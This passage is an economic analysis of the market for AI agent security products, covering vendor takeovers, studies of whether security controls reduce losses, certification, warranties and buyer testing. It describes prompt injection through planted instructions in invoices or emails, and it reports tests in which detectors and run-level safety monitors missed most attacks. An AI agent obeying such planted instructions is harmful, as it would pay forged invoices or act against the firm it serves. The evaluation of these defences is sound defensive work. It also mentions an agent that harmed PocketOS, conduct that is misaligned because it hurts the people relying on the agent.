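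Firms have been buying more cybersecurity tools from fewer vendors. PitchBook (2025) reports that the number of tools, presumably at a typical large organization, rose from 60 to 79 between 2018 and 2023, while the number of vendors fell from 16 to 12. The average vendor went from supplying about four tools to more than six. The figures end before most firms had agents, and they don't show whether customers preferred bundled tools or just found them cheaper.

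The chance of a takeover puts independents at a further disadvantage. If the firm in the example sees a one in five chance that the independent's product will disappear within three years, and switching to another would cost $200,000, the expected cost is $40,000. That is about $1.10 per user a month, slightly more than the independent's $1 lead over the $99 bundle. Gartner warns buyers that start-ups may offer a better fit but may also be acquired or have their products discontinued. Zeltser suggests asking what happens to the contract if the vendor is sold, whether the customer can take its data away, and how it would move to another product. An independent that put good answers in its contract could lower the buyer's expected cost.

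### What the sales figures suggest

F5's announcement that it is buying Zenity allows a rare estimate of an independent vendor's revenue. F5 expects Zenity to add $20 million to its sales in the fiscal year that ends in September 2027. The purchase should close between January and March 2027, so the $20 million covers roughly six to nine months, which implies annual revenue of $27 million to $40 million. F5 is paying about 17 to 26 times that. Globes reports that Zenity has 260 employees. If each costs $150,000 a year, which is a guess, staff alone cost $39 million, so Zenity probably still depended on its investors.

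F5 doesn't expect quick profits either. It cut its forecast of adjusted earnings per share for the year by 4.1% because of the cost of combining the products, and it expects its margins to start growing again only in fiscal 2029.

Palo Alto Networks' distribution had not made its AI security product, Prisma AIRS, common by early 2026. The product, which Protect AI was meant to strengthen, had just over 100 customers, according to Eberly's *Palo Alto Networks Advances Unified Security Platform in Fiscal Q2*. That number had more than tripled in one quarter, but the company's total revenue that quarter was $2.59 billion. Neither the customer count nor Zenity's revenue shows how many customers renew, which would be better evidence that they find the controls useful.

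Investors are still funding new independent vendors. *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* (Townsend, 2026) reports the September 2026 launch of AIR Security, which checks the plugins and other tools that agents use for malicious instructions and excessive permissions. By July, larger companies had bought slightly more than one in ten of the products in Zeltser's catalog, and some of the remaining vendors may stay independent for years. But each of Zenity's two founders will receive about $100 million in cash, and Vertex, an early backer, stands to make 20 to 30 times its first investment. Returns like these may lead other founders and investors to plan from the start to sell to a platform.

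## Do bought controls reduce losses, and can buyers tell?

To find out whether a control reduces losses, researchers have to compare firms that have it with similar firms that don't, because a vendor's sales and takeover price don't establish that its product works. Several researchers have made this comparison for cybersecurity, but the evidence on agent controls comes mostly from laboratory tests.

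### Results from cybersecurity

As with the surveys about agents, a simple comparison can make security look harmful because some firms buy controls after a breach. The same can happen when firms that attract attackers also buy more controls to begin with. Woods and Böhme warn in *SoK: Quantifying cyber risk* that such simple correlations give spurious results.

*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* (Gandal, Moore and colleagues, 2023) used a compulsory Israeli government survey to study 993 firms that knew about cybersecurity directives the government had issued in June 2017. The survey asked which of 20 security measures each firm used and whether it had handled a cyberattack in the past 12 months. The average firm used 15 measures, and 46% had handled an attack.

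The 384 firms that had fully implemented the directives used 1.1 more measures on average than the others. Of these firms, 42% had handled an attack, compared with 49% of the rest. The directives came out well before the attacks in the survey, so these firms probably had their extra measures in place first. The 7-point difference, divided by the 1.1 extra measures, suggests that each measure lowers the chance of an attack by about 6 percentage points.

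Whether a firm follows the directives serves as an instrumental variable, meaning it affects how many controls the firm has but has no other connection with incidents. The full estimates also adjust for each firm's size, industry and internet use.

| Change in the chance of an incident | Without the instrument | With the instrument | 95% range with the instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each extra measure | +2.3 points | −4.7 points | −10.2 to +0.8 |
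| All six basic measures | +9.5 points | −37.9 points | −81 to +5 |

The six basic measures are strong passwords, prompt updates, two-factor authentication, malware detection, encryption and software its maker still supports. For large, high-revenue firms that sell online and use cloud services, having all six lowers the estimated chance of an incident from 80% to 42%. Going from 13 of the 20 measures to 18 lowers it from 81% to 58%.

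The direction of these results is more convincing than their size, since both ranges just include zero (the p-value is 0.09). The method also assumes that firms that followed the directives were safer only because they had more measures. But Gandal and colleagues describe these firms as more vigilant, and vigilant firms may also configure their products properly and read the alerts. Even among firms with all six basic measures, 47% of those that had implemented the directives had handled an attack, compared with 65% of those that hadn't. Gandal and colleagues attribute this gap to timing, but it could also reflect how well the firms ran their controls. One bias probably works the other way, because some firms may have followed the directives in response to an attack, which would make the measures look less effective than they are.

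The survey also measured incidents rather than losses. It counted failed attacks that staff had to deal with, and only about a tenth of the firms with an incident reported any harm. It didn't count accidents, so it would have missed an agent that deleted a database by mistake. And some of the basic measures, such as strong passwords and prompt updates, depend more on what a firm does than on what it buys.

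Kwon and Johnson (2014) followed 2,386 health care organizations over five years and estimated how security investments made before a security failure, and those made after one, changed the rate of later failures. In one version of the analysis, which valued the controls at typical vendor prices, each unit of spending before a failure was associated with a 4% lower failure rate (a hazard ratio of 0.960). Each unit of spending after a failure was associated with a reduction of only 0.2%, which was not statistically significant. Where a law put pressure on the organizations, the 4% reduction shrank to about 1%.

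These figures support early spending, but they don't measure the return per dollar. Organizations that invest early may also be better run, although the model includes a correction for this. In *Security Risk Management* from Bitsight, which sells evaluations of firms' overall security, Johnson says a proactive firm's first step is to get such an evaluation.

A larger study of hospitals, *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017), was less encouraging. It matched more than 5,000 American hospitals with 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013 and found that more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches. The technology helped only at hospitals that built it into their daily work, and only after some time. At hospitals that adopted it mainly for appearances, breaches became more likely. However, the researchers couldn't observe which group a hospital belonged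 to. Their model sorted hospitals partly by how their breach rates changed over time, so the two groups were bound to have different results.

*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), a review of 18 studies, also concludes that how a firm runs a control matters more than whether it has one. In a study of Microsoft accounts, multi-factor authentication cut the risk of a break-in by 99%. But when the insurance broker Marsh compared eleven controls across firms rather than individual accounts, multi-factor authentication had the weakest association with fewer insurance claims, perhaps because firms leave some accounts unprotected.

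In Marsh's data, the strongest control was "hardening", which means configuring systems so that attackers have fewer ways in. Firms that did it were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim, compared with 2.92 times for the next best control. The closest equivalent for an agent is probably limiting what it can access, which a firm can often do without buying anything.

Simple comparisons can also make a control look more effective than it is. In another study in the review, 69% of ransomware victims with multi-factor authentication paid the ransom, compared with 81% of those without it. Multi-factor authentication doesn't restore files, so the difference is more likely because the firms using it were better prepared in general.

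### Tests of agent controls

Some controls for agents try to detect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested 15 openly available detection models, not closed commercial products, on the kind of data that agents receive from their tools.

A detector's score on one benchmark was a poor predictor of its score on another. The detector that did best on a benchmark of emails, tables and code caught 95% of the attacks there when Liu set it to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless items. At the same false-alarm rate, it caught 2% of the attacks in a test with a simulated office agent. Its training data included many of the first benchmark's inputs. The best detector in the two agent tests had been trained on data that resembled an agent's work, and it caught 82% of the attacks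 in one test and all of them in the other.

Suppose the manufacturer's one fraudulent invoice a year contains a planted instruction, and the company screens all 10,000 invoices. At a 1% false-alarm rate, staff would check about 100 harmless invoices, which would cost $300 at $3 each. A detector that catches 82% of attacks would save about $33,000 a year on average, and one that catches 2% would save about $800. A buyer who relied on the first benchmark would choose the detector that catches 2%.

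False alarm rates varied just as much. At their default settings, some detectors flagged no harmless data and others flagged most of it. One gave its highest danger score to a message confirming a password change. Liu's detection rates are upper limits, because the attacks were fixed in advance and a real attacker could adapt to the detector.

Detectors that watch an agent's whole run may do worse. In a preliminary test with two agent models, *ASEval* (2026) found that one general-purpose safety model caught 3% to 18% of harmful runs and another 3% to 6%. Some warnings also came too late to prevent the harm.

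These tests cover only software that has to recognize an attack, so they are a poor guide to permission limits or an undo feature.

Buyers have little published evidence about the safety of AI agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found no disclosed internal safety results for 25 of them and no information on outside testing for 23.

### The claim that standard controls fail in 92% of cases

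Erin Kenneally, who has written several papers on AI insurance, reviewed 357 publicly reported AI incidents from roughly April 2025 to March 2026 and judged whether a standard cyber control would plausibly have prevented or reduced the harm in each. Kenneally concluded that no standard control would have helped in 329 of them (about 92%) and that one would have partly helped in the other 28, according to Hinton's interview with Kenneally for Cyber Insurance News (November 2026).

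Kenneally judged what would have happened if the controls had been in place, so the finding does not show that firms had the controls and they failed. Many of the incidents also have little to do with security. For example, a firewall or password cannot stop a lawyer from filing a fake citation generated by a chatbot.

The result also depends on what counts as standard. Kenneally's examples are multi-factor authentication, software updates and tools that look for malicious activity. None of these would have stopped the agent at PocketOS, but a token limited to the agent's task probably would have. Security teams have recommended such narrow permissions for decades. The 92% is therefore good evidence that a firm's existing security products won't cover most AI harms, but it doesn't show whether products designed for agents would do better.

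Kenneally had made a similar argument in the position paper *Artificial Insurance* before counting the incidents, and now runs a company that plans to sell underwriters evidence about AI risk. The figure would be more reliable if a second person coded the same incidents without knowing the first set of answers.

Vendors' own claims are weaker. Kroll suggests that mature security reduces AI incidents, because fewer of the mature organizations in its survey had one. Box's *Control* argues nearly the opposite, that the most reliable operators report more incidents because they notice more of them. Both companies sell help with the problem, and either result can be used to promote it. Other figures are also limited. BCG's comparison of high and low adopters rests on 18 and 26 respondents, and Xu and colleagues assumed that interventions work when they calculated a 72% cut in tail loss.

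### The market for lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how bad products can drive out good ones when only the seller knows which is which. His example was used cars, some of which are "lemons" that soon break down.

Suppose half of the payment checks on the market are good and half are poor. These are invented figures for one customer for one year.

| | Good check | Poor check |
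|---|---|---|
| Losses it prevents | $60,000 | $10,000 |
| Vendor's cost | $40,000 | $5,000 |

Buyers would pay $50,000 for a check they could recognize as good, but if they can't tell, they will pay at most the average value, $35,000. That doesn't cover the good vendor's cost, so the good vendor leaves the market or cuts quality. Buyers then realize that only poor checks are left and pay at most $10,000. Nobody sells the good check, even though it would have created $20,000 of value for each customer.

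With these numbers, good vendors survive if buyers believe that at least 60% of the products are good. But a used-car buyer soon learns how good the car is, while a firm may use a poor payment check for years without seeing a forged invoice that would reveal the problem. Woods (2023) calls security products credence goods for this reason.

*Cybersecurity Technology Efficacy Research Report V1.0* (2020) applies Akerlof's argument to security products, using more than 100 interviews with buyers, vendors and others. eSecurity Planet's *Most Security Product Buyers Aren't Getting Promised Results* reports that Joe Hubback of the risk management company ISTARI, who led the study, said 90% of the people interviewed thought the technology they bought didn't deliver what vendors claimed.

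That is strong evidence of dissatisfaction, but it doesn't quite fit Akerlof's model, in which buyers know the average quality and pay accordingly, so on average they aren't disappointed. Buyers who are disappointed 90% of the time have been paying too much. Some may have believed the advertising, and others may have needed a product mainly to satisfy an auditor or customer and cared less about its quality.

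### What a certificate can tell a buyer

A good vendor can try to prove its quality by paying for a certificate that a poor vendor would struggle to get. AIUC, which also sells agent insurance, launched the best-known certificate for agents, AIUC-1, in 2025. AIUC-1 covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and harm to society.

AIUC-1 certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to *What is AIUC-1?* (2026) by Schellman, the first firm authorized to audit against the standard. AIUC looks for gaps in the company's controls, helps the company fix them, and then tests the agent for problems such as leaked data, invented answers and unsafe actions. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026) puts the number of attack scenarios in these tests at over 5,000. The auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether the agent conforms. The certificate lasts a year,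 with new tests every quarter.

Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three other AI standards and find that only AIUC-1 requires an agent to reach set scores in tests. ISO 42001, for example, requires testing but sets no pass mark. Some of the authors work for AIUC, but the difference is real. It matters to a buyer because a record of withstanding thousands of attacks is better evidence about an agent than a policy saying that someone should test it.

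Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, points out three weaknesses in the certification. The standard doesn't define an AI agent, so the company seeking the certificate decides which agent and tools the audit covers. The company also chooses its auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. Finally, AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them.

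In the lemons example, letting vendors try several auditors can undo the benefit of certification. Suppose certification adds $2,000 to the cost of serving each customer, every good check passes, and a poor one passes 30% of the time. A certified check is then worth about $48,000 on average, which covers the good vendor's cost of $42,000. If a poor vendor can try up to three auditors, its chance of passing rises to 66%. The average value of a certified check then falls to about $40,000, and the good vendor again can't cover its cost.

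AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. That incentive is sensible but may be weaker than it sounds. Mindgard, which sells testing tools, cites reports that AIUC arranges the insurance for a commission, while a partner insurer pays the claims. Some of the commission may depend on the size of the claims, but the partner would have a stronger reason to test carefully because its own capital is at risk.

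A certificate can also go out of date, because the company may change the agent's model or give it a new tool the day after a test. Mindgard found no published procedure for what happens when an agent fails a quarterly test. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results and to check which agent, model version and tools the audit covered. AIUC-1 certifies agents, so the manufacturer can't use it to choose between vendors' payment checks. Certifying its own invoice agent would, however, test the check it had chosen.

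Accreditation by an outside body solves part of the problem, because accredited bodies issue ISO 42001 certificates and no single company controls both the standard and the auditors. But an ISO 42001 certificate doesn't show whether an organization's invoice agent pays forged invoices. Buyers thus have a choice between a more independent certificate and one based on more testing. *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), a study of 243 hospitals, gives some reason to prefer the testing. It found that compliance had no effect on actual security at the hospitals with the most mature operations.

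Lawmakers are considering licensed verifiers for AI developers, which raise the same problem because the developer typically selects and pays the verifier. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes a Connecticut pilot in which the state may approve up to five private organizations whose certificates would help companies in court. The article favors compulsory insurance instead.

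### Warranties and insurers' approval

A vendor can also promise to pay if its product fails. In the lemons example, suppose a poor check fails badly in one year out of 10 and a good one in one year out of 50. A vendor that passes off a poor check as a good one can raise its price by up to $50,000. A $500,000 warranty would cancel that gain, because the vendor would expect to pay out $50,000 a year. The vendor of a good check would expect to pay out $10,000 a year, which it can afford. A $50,000 warranty would cost the vendor of a poor check only $5,000 a year, so both kinds of vendor would offer it and buyers couldn't use it to tell them apart.

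Real warranties often pay much less than their limits suggest. Woods lists security vendors' warranties with limits between $250,000 and $5 million, but notes that many have further conditions, such as a maximum of $1,000 per machine. Under that condition, a firm whose agent sent $60,000 to a thief from one machine would recover at most $1,000. *Cyber warranties* examined 15 of these warranties and found that they transfer little risk to the vendor but force vendors to reveal their products' limitations. A buyer may therefore learn more from a warranty's exclusions than from its limit.

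An insurer's approval could be a better signal if the insurer has compared products using its claims data, as some cyber insurers have. The 2024 review reports that firms that avoided certain providers of remote-access VPNs made fewer claims. But those firms may also have been more careful in other ways, so even claims data can mislead. Insurers have few claims to compare for agent controls, so approval may only mean that a product matches an item on a questionnaire.

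### Testing before buying

Buyers can test agent controls themselves by staging the attacks the controls are meant to stop. The manufacturer could run ten forged invoices through each product in a copy of its payment system. A check that catches 82% of forgeries would stop about eight, and one that catches 2% would probably stop none. The firm would need about 300 forgeries per product to tell a check that catches 82% from one that catches 90%, but it needs far fewer to avoid the worst products.

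Liu recommends testing with the agent's own data, setting a low false-alarm rate and finding out what the vendor trained the product on. The forgeries should be new, because a vendor may have built its product around the well-known ones. The manufacturer should also test the product on several hundred ordinary invoices, because the accounts department will soon switch off a check that holds back one in five.
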